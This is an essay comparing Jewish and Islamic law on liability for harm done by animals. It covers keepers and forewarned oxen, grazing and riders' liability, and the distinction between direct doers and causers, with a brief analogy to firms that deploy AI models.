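An ox may gore someone while it is left with a neighbour, hired out or lent, or after it is sold. Jewish law passes the duty to guard the ox to whoever holds it. The rabbis found it harder to decide what happens to the ox's record of goring when it changes hands, and who should pay when the new holder knows less about the ox than the person who handed it over.

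### The four keepers

Exodus 22 covers people who look after someone else's property. The rabbis found four kinds of *keeper* (shomer) there: an unpaid keeper, a paid keeper, a renter and a borrower. A keeper's first duty is to keep the property safe for its owner. The Mishnah's rules in Sefaria's *114 Shevuot 8/1-4* deal with an ox that the keeper can't return in good condition.

| What happened to the ox | Unpaid keeper | Paid keeper or renter | Borrower |
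|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stole it, or it got lost | Swears an oath, pays nothing | Pays | Pays |
| It died, broke a limb or fell into an army's hands | Swears an oath, pays nothing | Swears an oath, pays nothing | Pays |

An unpaid keeper must swear, among other things, that he was not negligent, so he pays if he was. A borrower owes nothing if the ox dies from the ordinary work he borrowed it for. Otherwise he carries nearly all the risk, which seems fair because he uses the animal for free.

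If the ox harms somebody else, all four kinds of keeper are liable in the owner's place under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9*. On a loss of 100, a keeper who failed to guard the ox pays 100 if it was forewarned and 50 if it was harmless.

In *Damages to Property*, Maimonides ruled that an unpaid keeper need only give the ox ordinary guarding, while other keepers must give it superior guarding. Suppose a harmless ox gets out despite ordinary guarding and does damage of 100. A paid keeper owes 50, but if the keeper is unpaid, the owner owes it instead. So an owner who asks a neighbour to mind his ox as a favour is still responsible for the precautions the neighbour never promised to take.

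The usual text also contains the puzzling ruling that the owner pays when the keeper guarded the ox excellently. Joseph Karo cited a letter to the scholars of Lunel in southern France, attributed to Maimonides, which describes the text as faulty. The corrected version simply exempts such a keeper. If the letter is genuine, the theory that owners pay merely because they own the animal loses some of its best evidence.

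The duty to guard does not pass to a legally incompetent person. In the Mishnah, as translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *Tractate Bava Kama*, an owner who hands his animals to a deaf-mute, a minor or a person of unsound mind pays if they break away and do damage, but if he hands them to a shepherd, the shepherd becomes liable instead. Maimonides held the owner liable even if the ox was tied up, and even if the child guarded it excellently and it dug its way out. The owner would have been excused if he had guarded the ox that well himself, so Maimonides must have thought that handing it to a child was already negligent. The Ra'avad, a twelfth-century Provençal critic of Maimonides' code, objected, but the Shulchan Aruch accepted the ruling. The rule is stricter than the one for fire, where a man who sends a fire out with a child is liable only before Heaven.

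A keeper who passes the ox on to a second keeper is still liable to the victim. Maimonides imagined the victim asking the first keeper why he hadn't guarded the ox himself, and telling him to pay and then sue the man he gave it to. But if the keeper gives the ox to his son, a member of his household or his helper, that person takes his place. According to the notes, the owner should have expected a keeper to use such people. The Talmud similarly takes the shepherd in the Mishnah to have left the flock with his apprentice, as shepherds commonly did.

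Maimonides also considered an ox left with five people, one of whom is careless. If it takes all five to hold the ox, the careless one pays alone. If the other four could have managed without him, they are liable too. Under the *Tur*, a fourteenth-century code, the four pay instead of the careless man, unless they told him that they were giving up their own responsibility because of his carelessness.

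### Why should the keeper owe the victim anything?

A keeper's agreement is with the owner, so it isn't obvious why he owes money to a stranger whose ox was gored. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Watchman's Liability (56b)* gives two explanations. The first is that the keeper controls the animal. The Tosafot, medieval glosses on the Talmud by French and German scholars, discuss why a robber pays for damage done by an animal he has stolen. One of their answers is that, for damage, anyone able to guard an animal counts as its owner, which could also apply to a keeper. The second explanation is that a keeper pays because he undertook to guard the animal, and the undertaking covered the harm it might do.

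The control theory and the undertaking theory should give different answers when someone agrees to look after an ox but not to be liable for its damage. Under the control theory he should pay, because he has the ox. Yet Maimonides ruled that the owner pays, and several passages in the Talmud make the keeper's liability depend on what he agreed to. The Hazon Ish, who defended the control theory, replied that the owner still has the power to guard the ox. That is possible, but the lower standard for unpaid keepers is also easier to explain as a limited promise, and the lecture favors the undertaking theory.

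Those who agreed that a keeper's undertaking matters still disagreed about what he undertakes if nobody mentions damage. Maimonides' commentators understood him to mean that the keeper is responsible for damage unless he says otherwise, while the Ra'avad thought he is responsible only if he says so. So if nothing was said, a careless keeper of a forewarned ox owes the whole 100 on Maimonides' view and nothing on the Ra'avad's.

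The owner's release from liability also needs explaining. One suggestion is that giving an ox to a capable adult is a precaution, like putting it behind a fence. The lecture calls this unsatisfactory because a keeper, unlike a fence, has a will of his own. It favors the explanation that the law lets an owner put forward a substitute who is competent and can be made to pay. The Hazon Ish ruled on similar grounds that an owner still pays if he gave the ox to a slave or a married woman, who had no money of their own under the law. But the lecture would not extend this to a keeper who is merely poor or good at dodging his debts.

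The victim therefore bears some of the risk that a keeper can't pay. Suppose the keeper is bankrupt and the loss is 100. If the ox was harmless, Maimonides lets the victim collect his 50 from the ox itself, and the keeper then owes the owner 50. If the ox was forewarned, the keeper personally owes the 100, and according to the notes the victim has no claim on the ox. He may get nothing, and so be worse off than if the ox had never gored before.

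### The borrowed ox

The hardest case is in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 40*. A man borrows an ox that he believes is harmless but is in fact forewarned, and it gores. A *baraita*, a teaching from the period of the Mishnah that is not included in it, has the owner and the borrower each pay half of the loss.

The rabbis of the Talmud tested this split by imagining the two men arguing. The borrower first objects, "I borrowed an ox; I did not borrow a lion." Rav concluded that the baraita must be about a borrower who knew that the ox gored but didn't know that it was legally forewarned. The borrower then objects that he agreed to take an ox that was not forewarned. The owner answers that the borrower would have owed half the damages for that ox too, so he should pay half now.

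The borrower argues that half damages for a harmless ox are paid from the value of the ox, not from his own money. The owner agrees, but replies that the borrower would then have had to replace the ox. This reply works only up to the ox's value. If the ox was worth 30, the borrower would have lost 30, not 50, though neither the Talmud here nor Maimonides mentions such a limit.

The borrower's next plea is stronger. He argues that half damages are a fine, so with a harmless ox he could have confessed and owed nothing. Even if they are compensation, he could have smuggled the ox to the marsh, where the victim could not have collected from it. The rabbis had no direct answer and limited the case to one in which the court seized the ox before he had time to do either.

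The owner can then complain that the borrower let the court seize the ox. The borrower replies that the court would have taken it from the owner too. The owner says he would have hidden it in the marsh. But hiding a forewarned ox would not help him, because its owner pays damages from all his property. If the owner has no other property, the borrower relies on a rule of Rabbi Natan, under which a court may collect a debt directly from the debtor's own debtor. The borrower owes the owner an ox and the owner owes the victim damages, so the borrower could hand over the ox to satisfy the victim.

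Maimonides kept the equal split but left out the condition that the court had seized the ox first. The Ra'avad objected that without it the split doesn't apply. Maimonides also added the result for a borrower who had no idea that the ox gored. He pays nothing, because a goring ox is harder to guard and he never agreed to guard one. With the Mishnah's ordinary rule for keepers, this gives three results for a forewarned ox that does damage of 100 while a careless borrower has it:

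| What the borrower knew | Borrower pays | Owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its goring | 0 | 100 |
| That it gored, but not that it was forewarned | 50 | 50 |
| That it was forewarned | 100 | 0 |

The borrower has the same control over the ox in all three cases, and only his knowledge changes. Liability depends on control and knowledge together. An owner who knows about the danger can't escape liability just by handing the ox to someone who doesn't, and where two people each have part of what is needed, the law may divide the payment. A firm that deploys an AI model built by another firm can be in much the same position as the middle borrower.

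Rabbi Chaim Soloveitchik used the equal split to ask whether an owner stops being responsible when a keeper takes charge of his animal. Either the whole responsibility passes to the keeper, or only the duty to pay does and the owner remains responsible. He thought the split pointed to the second, since it is hard to see why the owner should make up the missing half if he were no longer responsible at all. As Yeshivat Har Etzion explains, this matters if the owner sees his ox wandering loose while the keeper does nothing. An owner who is still responsible has to step in, and is negligent if he doesn't.

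The Ra'avad went further in one respect and thought that the owner is always liable to the victim. The victim sues the owner, and the owner sues the keeper. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out who promised what to whom, and the owner, who chose the keeper, bears the risk that the keeper is bankrupt.

### Does the record stay with the ox?

In a second case from the same baraita, a man borrows a harmless ox, it becomes forewarned while he has it, and he gives it back. It then gores again and does damage of 100. The owner pays 50, the borrower pays nothing, and the victim bears the other 50. Although the ox has gored at least four times, it counts as harmless in its owner's hands.

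The two cases seem to contradict each other. In the first, the ox stays forewarned when it goes to the borrower, and in the second it stops being forewarned when it comes home. The Talmud records three answers. Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century rabbi in Galilee, thought the two rulings came from different teachers who disagreed. Rabbah thought an ox's forewarned status survives a change of hands, but that the owner in the second case can object that the borrower had no power to make somebody else's ox forewarned. Rav Pappa thought a change of hands does cancel that status, but that lending an ox does not count as one, because "wherever it goes, the name of its owner is upon it".

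Maimonides adopted Rav Pappa's phrase and ruled that a change of hands cancels the ox's record. Oddly, under this ruling, taking the ox to the borrower's house doesn't count as a change, but bringing it back does. Rabbah's answer avoids this problem and gives a better reason for protecting the owner, who had no control over how the borrower treated his ox.

Earlier rabbis had disagreed about the same question when a minor's ox became forewarned in a steward's care and the minor then grew up. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 39*, Rabbi Meir says the ox counts as harmless again, and Rabbi Yosei says it is still forewarned. Rabbi Meir's pupil Sumakhos agreed with him and applied the same rule to an owner who comes back from overseas. If the ox then causes a loss of 100, the owner pays 50 according to Rabbi Meir and 100 according to Rabbi Yosei.

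A sale could cancel the ox's record because Exodus 21:29 requires a warning to the ox's *owner*, and the person who now has the ox never received one. It can also be argued that the record should stand, since the ox still has the habit. If the three days of testimony prove the animal's character, a sale should make no difference, but if their purpose is to notify the owner, each new owner needs his own notice.

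The law treats a sale as a real change of hands, so a forewarned ox counts as harmless again when it passes to a buyer. The notice theory explains this fairly well when the buyer knows nothing of the ox's past. It doesn't explain why a buyer who knew about the three gorings should also pay only half, and Maimonides didn't make the rule depend on what the new owner knew. With a borrowed ox, informal knowledge that it gored was enough to make the borrower liable for 50. After a sale, only a formal warning seems to matter. An owner could presumably exploit this by selling a dangerous ox to his cousin, and the victim of its next attack would bear half the loss.

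A steward who manages an ox for orphans controls the animal but has no financial stake in it. Rabbi Yohanan thought damages for a forewarned ox should come from the orphans' property, since otherwise nobody would agree to be a steward. Rabbi Yosei bar Hanina thought the steward should pay and recover the money when the orphans grow up. The victim gets paid either way, but under the second rule the steward may wait years to be repaid.

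The borrower's regret at letting the court take the ox comes up again when an ox in a keeper's care kills a person. In *Baba Kamma 45*, the keeper may properly return the ox before the court sentences it. If he returns it after the sentence, when it is worthless, the majority say that the return doesn't count and he must pay for the ox. Rabbi Jacob says that it does count. *Bava Kamma* explains that they disagree about whether a court can condemn an ox in its absence. If the ox must be present, the owner can blame the keeper for letting the court take it.

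### Selling a goring ox

Maimonides required a seller who knows of a defect to tell the buyer. Whether goring counts as a defect depends on what the buyer wants the ox for, since it matters a great deal for ploughing and hardly at all for slaughter.

Rav and Shmuel disagreed about a buyer who discovers that his new ox gores. Rav let him cancel the sale, because most people buy oxen for ploughing. Shmuel let the seller answer that he had sold it for slaughter, because what most people do is not enough reason to make someone give up money he already holds. The Talmud limits their dispute to a buyer who buys oxen for both purposes, at a time when meat is so expensive that the price does not show which use he had in mind. Maimonides followed Shmuel, but he cancelled the sale if the seller knew that this buyer bought oxen only for ploughing.

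A seller must usually refund the price of a defective animal even if he did not know of the defect, as when an ox with no molars starves among the buyer's cattle before anyone notices. Maimonides made an exception for a broker who buys an animal and resells it without keeping it in the meantime. The broker owes nothing if he swears that he did not know of the defect, because the buyer should have examined the ox and returned it while it was alive.

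These rules protect the buyer, but they also affect a stranger whom the ox later injures. Suppose the seller did not tell the buyer that the ox was forewarned. If the sale stands, the ox counts as harmless again, so on a loss of 100 the buyer pays 50, the stranger bears 50, and the seller, who knew of the danger, pays nothing. If the sale was void, the ox presumably belonged to the seller all along and was still forewarned. By analogy with the borrower who knew nothing, the buyer would then owe nothing and the seller the full 100.

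## Animals in Islamic law: no liability by default, and the exceptions

Jewish law begins with an owner's duty to guard his animal, whereas Islamic jurists began with a saying of Muhammad that seems to free the owner from all liability. In the version collected by Muslim, "No requital is payable for a wound caused by an animal", nor for someone who falls into a well or dies in a mine. The Arabic word for the animal, *'ajma'*, means a creature that cannot speak, and the word for the injury, *jubar*, means that nobody owes anything for it. Islamweb's *Ruling on damage caused by a domesticated animal to someone's farm* quotes the jurist Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328) as writing that scholars agreed the saying was authentic.

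Abu Dawud, another ninth-century collector of hadith, explained that the saying refers to an animal that is loose, with nobody in charge of it, and that does its harm by day. Later jurists set similar limits. *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence* (Farhan, 2025) lists the people whose involvement takes a case outside the rule, namely a driver, a leader or a rider, and anyone who strikes, goads or frightens the animal. Article 929 of the Mejelle accordingly frees the owner only from damage that the animal causes "of its own volition".

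An owner can also lose this protection through neglect. Altun's (2023) analysis of AI in Islamic law, *Yapay Zekâ Üzerine Fıkhî Bir Analiz*, gives the examples of an owner who lets an animal loose where he should have tied it up, or drives it fast where he should have gone slowly. The hadith's exemption for wells has a similar limit. According to a passage on IslamQA, a man who digs a well in his own courtyard must keep it from harming passers-by, and he pays for the harm if he leaves it untended.

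The rule of no liability has two exceptions, one for people who control the animal and one for owners who neglect it. The schools disagreed most about neglect in cases where livestock got into someone's crops.

### David, Solomon and the sheep

In Qur'an 21:78–79, David and Solomon judge a dispute over some people's sheep that strayed into a field at night. God gives Solomon the understanding of the case, though he gave both of them judgment and knowledge. The passage doesn't mention what either of them decided.

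Early Muslim commentators supplied the two judgments. David awarded the sheep to the field's owner because the flock was worth about as much as the ruined crop. Solomon let the field's owner keep the sheep and take their milk, wool and lambs while the herder had to work the field until it was as it had been on the night of the damage. Each man then took back his own property.

If the crop and the flock were each worth 100, David's judgment would fully compensate the grower but take away the herder's livelihood. Under Solomon's, the herder loses a season's income and a good deal of labour but keeps his flock, while the grower gets his field restored and has something to live on in the meantime. This helps explain why the commentators thought Solomon's judgment was better.

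The remedies come from the commentators, so jurists could not treat them as rules laid down in the Qur'an. They could rely on the verse itself for a smaller point, since its Arabic verb refers to sheep grazing at night without a shepherd. In the commentators' account, both judges held the herder liable for the damage.

### Al-Bara's camel

The more important case concerns al-Bara ibn Azib, a companion of Muhammad, whose she-camel got into a garden and damaged it. Muhammad ruled that garden owners must guard their gardens by day and animal owners must guard their animals by night, so owners were responsible for any damage their animals did at night.

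The camel's past behaviour seems not to have affected the ruling, which in both versions depends on the time of day and which Muhammad applied to livestock in general. In Abu Dawud's version, the camel was in the habit of eating people's crops. In Ibn Majah's, as HadithWeb translates it, she "used to wander free". If al-Bara had paid because he knew about her habit, the case would be close to the Jewish rule on the forewarned ox.

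Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hanbal accepted the rule. The eleventh-century Spanish jurist Ibn Abd al-Barr defended it by pointing to ordinary farming practice. Herders graze their animals and growers watch their orchards by day, so a herder whose sheep stray at noon has followed normal practice, and the grower should have been there. At night the grower is asleep and the animals should be shut in. On this reasoning, the rule ought to be reversed where herds graze and growers keep watch at night.

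Abu Hanifa and Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century Spanish jurist outside the four schools, rejected the distinction and held that the owner owes nothing for what his animal does by itself, by day or night. They read the saying about the dumb beast as a general rule, and some scholars also thought the report about the camel was weak. In Malik's version, the narrator, Haram ibn Sa'd ibn Muhayyisa, belonged to a later generation than Muhammad's companions and did not name the companion he got it from. Ibn Abd al-Barr conceded the gap but replied that the report was famous, that trustworthy scholars had transmitted it and that the scholars of the Hijaz, the region of Mecca and Medina, had accepted it.

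The saying about the dumb beast is the better attested of the two, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a general rule can have exceptions, and the Hanafis themselves made one for riders. They would presumably answer that a rider acts, whereas the owner of a straying camel does not. But a herder who leaves the pen open at nightfall has also made a choice, and Hanafi law accepts that an owner can be at fault for doing nothing. Under Article 929, an owner who knows that his animal is eating someone's property and doesn't stop it must pay.

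The majority view is also less strict than the hadith might suggest. According to Islamweb, the herder pays for night damage only if he was negligent in shutting his animals in. By day, he still pays if he sends his herd into or close to someone's farm. The Hanafis would also make him pay for sending it in. Under Article 931, anyone who puts an animal on another person's land without permission pays for any damage it does there, even if he has walked away. He owes nothing if the animal breaks loose and enters by itself.

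The table shows what a herder owes when his sheep eat 100 worth of a neighbour's crop.

| How the sheep got in | Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali | Hanafi | Jewish law |
|---|---|---|---|
| They wandered from ordinary pasture by day | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| They got out at night because he left the pen open | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| They got out at night although he had shut them in properly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He drove them in | 100 | 100 | 100 |

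The first row matters most in practice because most grazing happens by day. The Islamic schools agree on this case, leaving growers to pay for their own watchmen or bear the loss.

### Riders, leaders and drivers

When a person was in charge of an animal, jurists asked which parts of it he could control. Ja'far al-Sadiq (died 765), whom most Shi'i Muslims count as their sixth imam, reasoned this way in a report in Thaqalayn's *Chapter on What is Obligatory When an Animal Strikes a Person*. He said that a man riding along a road pays for what his animal strikes with its forelegs but not with its hind legs, because those are behind him. He added that a man leading an animal also controls its forelegs and can put them where he wishes.

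The Hanbali manual *Manar al-Sabil* has nearly the same rule. A rider, leader or driver who is able to manage the animal pays for its bite or for trampling, but not for a kick, because he can stop it from treading on something but can't stop it from kicking.

A hadith in Abu Dawud's collection exempts kicks from liability, and Abu Dawud explained that this means kicks by an animal that someone is riding. The modern scholar al-Albani graded the report weak, according to HADITH.One. Early practice may be better evidence. Ibn Sirin, who died in 729, reported that the generation before him held people liable for an animal's trampling but not for its kicks, as HadithWeb records.

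Al-Bukhari's chapter on the hadith collects several other early opinions that draw fine distinctions between cases. According to Ibn Sirin, people had to pay for harm that resulted from pulling on the reins. Hammad, a jurist of Kufa in Iraq, allowed no claim for a kick unless someone had goaded the animal. The judge Shurayh allowed none when the animal was hitting back at a person who had struck it. Al-Sha'bi, also of Kufa, held that someone who tires an animal out by driving it hard must pay for what it strikes, but someone who walks behind it at an easy pace need not.

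These opinions are consistent if liability depends on how far the person contributed to the particular injury, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that he pays simply because he was there.

The rule on kicks is harder to apply to a driver, who walks behind the animal and can see its hind legs. The twelfth-century Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani discussed this case in his *Hidaya*. Al-Quduri, an earlier Hanafi, had held the driver liable for kicks as well, but most of the school's scholars exempted him because he has no rein on the leg, even though he can see it. The Mejelle followed the majority, and its Article 933 treats leaders and drivers exactly like riders.

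Under the Mejelle, everyone has the right to use public roads with an animal, so a rider does not pay for harm he could not have avoided. He has no right to stop there, so he is liable for much more if he does.

| Harm | Ridden, led or driven along the road | Stopped or tied up on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, or a blow from the forefeet or head | Pays | Pays |
| Kick with the hind legs, or a swish of the tail | Nothing | Pays |
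| Mud splashed on someone's clothes | Nothing | Pays |

The second column does not apply to places set aside for animals, such as horse markets. In a hadith that supports the stricter rule, Muhammad makes a person who stops an animal in a street or market pay for what it treads on. Someone who turns an animal loose on the road also pays for any injury it causes.

Trampling has the strictest rule. Article 936 treats a rider whose animal tramples something as having destroyed it himself, so he pays "in every case", even on his own land. Under Article 930, an owner owes nothing for other blows on his own land, such as a kick or a butt. In one English translation of that article he is liable, but the next article refers back to it as a rule of no liability, so the translation has evidently lost a "not".

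Under Article 937, a rider is not responsible if he can't restrain an animal that refuses the bit. This is more lenient than Article 92 seems to be towards a careful driver who has a heart attack and crashes his car. One explanation is that a bolting horse has a will of its own and is no longer under the rider's control, whereas a car does only what its driver causes it to do, even if he causes it by collapsing. Muslim jurists have had to compare animals with vehicles, and *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-‘Ajma’ Jubar)* (2024) concludes that the law on animals can sometimes be extended to vehicles.

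### When several people or animals are involved

In reports in Thaqalayn, Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, held the person leading an animal, the person driving it from behind and the rider all liable. When an animal with two riders killed or injured a man, Ali divided the compensation equally between them, so on a loss of 100 each would pay 50. In another report, a man put his slave on an animal that then trampled somebody, and Ja'far made the master pay.

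Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, wrote in his *Mughni* that when two people ride one animal, the front rider bears the whole liability rather than half of it, because he directs the animal and can hold it back. If the front rider is a child or an invalid and the one behind is managing the animal, the one behind pays instead. Someone leading an animal and someone driving it share liability. If there is a rider as well, Ibn Qudama recorded different opinions on whether all three pay, only the rider pays, or perhaps only the leader pays.

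The Hanafis disagreed about who pays for trampling when an animal has both a rider and a driver. Al-Marghinani reported one opinion that only the rider pays, because the animal treads with his weight on it and so he does the harm himself, while the driver only helps to cause it. The other opinion was that both pay.

When two tied-up animals fight, liability under the Mejelle depends on which owners had a right to use the place and, if neither did, on who came first. If a visitor ties up his horse on another man's land without permission, he pays if his horse kills the landowner's, but the landowner owes nothing if his horse kills the visitor's. If both owners had the right to use the place, neither pays. If neither had the right, the second to arrive pays for harm to the first one's animal, since he could see the danger when he tied up his own, but the first pays nothing for harm to the second's.

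### Warning the owner of a dangerous animal

The last part of Article 929 covers animals known to be destructive, such as a bull that gores or a dog that bites. If someone living in the district or village warns the owner to tie up such an animal, and he lets it loose anyway, he must pay when it destroys another person's animal or property.

Suppose again that an ox worth 200 is killed and leaves a carcass worth 40. Under the Mejelle, which has no half payment, the owner of the bull that killed it owes nothing if nobody had warned him and the full 160 if he ignored a warning. Jewish law would charge him 80 before his bull became forewarned and 160 afterwards.

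That warning is much easier to give than the Jewish one, which requires three days of attacks and witnesses testifying in court. Any resident can give the Islamic warning, but the animal must already be known for its bad character, so a malicious neighbour can't make the owner of a placid ox liable just by complaining.

The Mejelle's rule on dangerous walls, in Article 928, is similar but more detailed. The owner of a wall that collapses on someone's property pays only if he was warned that it was likely to fall and had enough time to pull it down. The warning must come from someone who lives in the house if the wall threatens a house, or from someone with a right of way if it threatens a private road. Anyone may give the warning if the wall stands over a public highway. The rule for animals is closer to the one for public highways, presumably because a loose bull may attack anybody in the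 village.

Requiring a warning protects owners who didn't know their animal was dangerous, but it may also protect some who did. If a man has watched his bull gore three oxen but no neighbour has warned him, the article's wording doesn't make him pay for the fourth. This seems inconsistent with the earlier sentence about crops, where knowing what the animal is doing is enough to make the owner liable. A court could perhaps hold him liable by treating his failure to tie up the bull as neglect.

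Some jurists went further and held owners at fault for keeping the animal at all. In the passage on IslamQA, a man is liable for harm done by a dog because keeping it was a transgression. Rabbi Eliezer relied on a similar idea when he said that the only way to guard a forewarned ox is to slaughter it.

Under the Mejelle, an owner who was warned and tied up his bull seems to owe nothing if the rope snaps and the bull does harm, because he did not let it loose. In Maimonides' ruling, proper guarding excuses the owner of a forewarned ox but not the owner of a harmless one. The Mejelle avoids this anomaly because the owner of a bull with no record owes nothing to begin with.

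Jewish law has informal warnings too. In the Talmud, as Sefaria presents it, when goats waiting in the market for slaughter do damage there, the court warns their owner two or three times. If he ignores the warnings, he has to slaughter the goats at once and take his money.

### Opposite starting points

Jewish and Islamic law agree most when an owner knew about the danger and did nothing, or when somebody was directing the animal as it caused the harm. They differ most when an animal with no record of causing harm does something nobody had reason to expect. If such an ox gores, Jewish law makes its owner pay for half the loss, while Islamic law leaves the whole loss with the victim.

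The two legal traditions also disagree about what excuses an owner. When an animal ate or trampled something, the rabbis looked mainly at where it happened. Muslim jurists cared more about who was with the animal, and most also considered the time of day. Jewish law halves the payment for a first kick because kicking is unusual, whereas Muslim jurists exempted riders from paying for kicks because a rider can't prevent them.

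The default matters most when the evidence is poor, since a victim who has to prove negligence may know nothing about the state of the herder's pen. Altun compares the Islamic rule with Article 67 of the current Turkish Code of Obligations, under which whoever looks after an animal must compensate for the damage it does unless he proves that he took the care needed to prevent that damage. Both rules excuse a careful owner, and Altun considers them similar, but the Turkish rule makes the keeper prove his care. That is closer to the view of those rabbinic authorities who thought an owner must pay unless he can show that he guarded his ox.

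## Direct and indirect causes when several people contribute to a harm

Suppose a man digs a well in a public road and somebody else drives a neighbour's animal into it. The harm would not have happened without both acts. Under Article 90 of the Mejelle, printed in *Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence*, only the driver pays for the animal.

Muslim jurists called the driver the *direct doer* (mubashir), because his own act produced the harm, and the digger the *causer* (mutasabbib), because he only created the conditions for it. The rabbis had no such pair of terms and dealt with the same problem through rules on fire, pits and indirect damage. They sometimes excused the causer even when the victim had nobody else to sue.

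### Direct doers and causers

One act can make a person both a doer and a causer. In an example from the Mejelle, a man cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, and the lamp falls and breaks. He destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly (English text on the website of IIUM, a Malaysian university).

Under Articles 92 and 93, a direct doer pays even if he meant no harm, but a causer pays only if he "acted intentionally". Someone who slips and falls on another person's goods must therefore pay for them, as must someone who destroys goods he believed were his own. Article 924 makes the man who dug the well in a public road without permission pay even if an animal wandered in on its own, although Article 93, read literally, would excuse him because he did not mean to kill it. If he dug the well on his own land, he owes nothing.

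Article 924 therefore requires *transgression* (ta'addi), meaning that the causer did something he had no right to do. *If the direct actor and the causer coexist* (Algmaty, 2026) collects the maxims on this subject. Some require the causer to have acted deliberately, and another requires him to have transgressed. Only the transgression requirement fits the case of the well. Intention still matters when the act is otherwise lawful. For example, a hunter whose shot frightens an animal into breaking its leg owes nothing unless he fired in order to frighten it.

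There is good reason to treat causers more leniently than people who do harm directly. Nobody has a right to break another person's jar, but people often create conditions for accidents through ordinary activities such as digging wells, building walls and hunting. If every causer had to pay, landowners would be liable for injuries to anyone who strayed onto their land.

Sometimes the victim contributes to the harm. If a man drags someone's clothes and tears them, he pays their full value. If he only takes hold of them and the owner tears them by pulling away, he pays half. He also pays half if he sits on a woman's skirt and she tears it by standing up without noticing. Her own movement halves her compensation, even though she did nothing wrong.

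Rosensweig and Maged (2023), in *Contributory Negligence and Comparative Negligence in Jewish Tort Theory*, look for a similar reduction in Talmudic cases. They also discuss sources that would deny such a victim any payment. Commentators explained this denial either by the victim's fault or by his part in causing the harm.

The Mejelle has a different rule for stolen goods. If one man wrongfully takes a horse worth 100 and another destroys it while the taker still has it, the owner can claim the 100 from either. If the taker pays, he can recover the money from the destroyer, but the destroyer cannot recover anything from the taker. The destroyer, as the direct doer, should still end up with the loss, as he would under Article 90, but the owner no longer bears the risk that the destroyer has no money.

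For killings, Algmaty cites a hadith about a man who holds a victim while someone else kills him. The killer is put to death and the holder is imprisoned. The Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani (died 1834) took this to mean that the holder does not share in the killing, however necessary his help was. Malik held instead that both should be put to death if the holder knew the other man meant to kill.

### When the doer cannot answer for the harm

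Holding the doer liable before the causer works badly when the doer is an animal, or a person who did nothing wrong. One of the wordings in Algmaty's collection therefore holds the doer liable unless that is impossible. A longer one, from the fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist Ibn Rajab, makes liability depend on whether the doer's act arose from what the causer did. If it did not, the doer pays alone. If it did, the causer pays alone when the doer was blameless, and they share the liability when the doer was also in the wrong.

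Article 80 of the Mejelle gives a case in which the person who most directly causes a loss is blameless. Witnesses testify, the court orders the defendant to hand over some property, and the witnesses then retract their testimony. The judge's order caused the loss, but he was right to rely on the evidence he had. The judgment stands, and the witnesses must pay the defendant what the property was worth. Responsibility can also be shared. When someone committed murder under threat, Hanbali jurists held both the killer and the man who threatened him responsible.

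The two best-known examples concern a man thrown to what should be his death. Both appear in *Minhaj al-Talibin*, a manual by al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist in Syria. In the first, the victim is thrown off a height and a swordsman cuts him in two as he falls. Only the swordsman faces retaliation, meaning execution at the demand of the victim's family. In the second, the victim is thrown into water deep enough to drown him, but a whale swallows him first. The thrower faces retaliation, according to the stronger opinion in the school.

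In both cases the victim would have died anyway, but someone or something else killed him first. The swordsman was a responsible person who chose to kill, so the law could treat the death as his doing. A whale cannot commit a crime or owe a debt, so if its act displaced the thrower's as the cause, nobody would answer for the death.

If the water was too shallow to drown anyone and the thrower did not know about the whale, al-Nawawi spared him retaliation, but later Shafi'i commentators still made him owe blood money. The thrower therefore has to pay if no one else is responsible, but he faces execution only if he meant to put the victim in mortal danger.

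### The opened cage

The schools disagreed about a man who opens someone else's cage and lets the bird escape. He is a causer who transgressed, because he had no right to open the cage. But he didn't take the bird, and it could have stayed in the cage.

Abu Hanifa and his pupil Abu Yusuf held that a man who opens a cage owes nothing if the bird flies away. The twelfth-century Hanafi jurist al-Kasani explained that every living creature has a choice, so the loss results from the bird's choice to leave. He compared this to taking the fetters off someone's slave, who then runs away. Slitting a skin of oil is different, because oil has no choice about flowing out.

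Muhammad al-Shaybani, another pupil of Abu Hanifa, thought the bird was more like the oil. Birds fly by nature, so anyone who opens a cage should expect the bird to leave. The Mejelle adopted this result. Article 922 makes the man pay for the bird, as he must for an animal that escapes when he opens a stable.

The Malikis and Hanbalis also made the man who opened the cage pay. Ibn Qudama argued that the bird was the direct cause, but since a bird cannot be liable, its act is disregarded and the liability falls on the man. The same reasoning makes the thrower liable in the whale case.

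Al-Nawawi took a middle position. The man pays if the bird flies off at once, but not if it sits there for a while first. Al-Nawawi treats any delay as a sign that the bird chose to leave. Courts can apply this rule easily, but an owner loses his claim even if his bird was slow to leave only because it was drowsy.

Abu Hanifa did not hold a person who opened a cage liable for the lost bird. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for blaming the direct doer before the indirect causer, which is that a responsible person stepped in and did the harm. Article 925 of the Mejelle excuses the causer only if "some other person" directly destroyed the thing, and a bird is not a person. Abu Hanifa's view is more consistent with his other rulings on animals, since he also excused the owner of a camel that strays into a garden at night. But the cases differ, because the owner had a right to keep a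 camel and the person who opened a neighbour's cage had no right to do so.

### Is a fire the lighter's arrow or his property?

The rabbis faced a similar difficulty with fire, which a person starts but the wind carries. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 22*, Rabbi Yohanan and his colleague Resh Lakish disagree about why the person who lit the fire has to pay for the damage. Rabbi Yohanan compares the fire to an arrow that person shot, so the damage is the person's own act. Resh Lakish compares it to the person's property, so the person pays as they would for damage done by their ox.

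Each comparison has a weakness. An arrow flies by the archer's own force, but a fire needs wind to spread. Property is something solid that a person can hold, and a flame isn't.

The rabbis tested the two theories on a dog that steals a cake baked on hot coals. The dog eats the cake at a stack of grain, and a coal stuck to the cake sets the stack alight. The Mishnah makes the dog's owner pay in full for the cake and half for the stack. The half payment fits Rabbi Yohanan's theory, which treats the fire like an arrow shot by the dog, because an owner pays half for damage done by things his animal propels, such as pebbles. The ruling is harder for Resh Lakish to explain, because the coal belonged to the owner of the cake. He therefore proposed that the dog threw the coal, and that the Mishnah's half payment covers only the spot where it landed.

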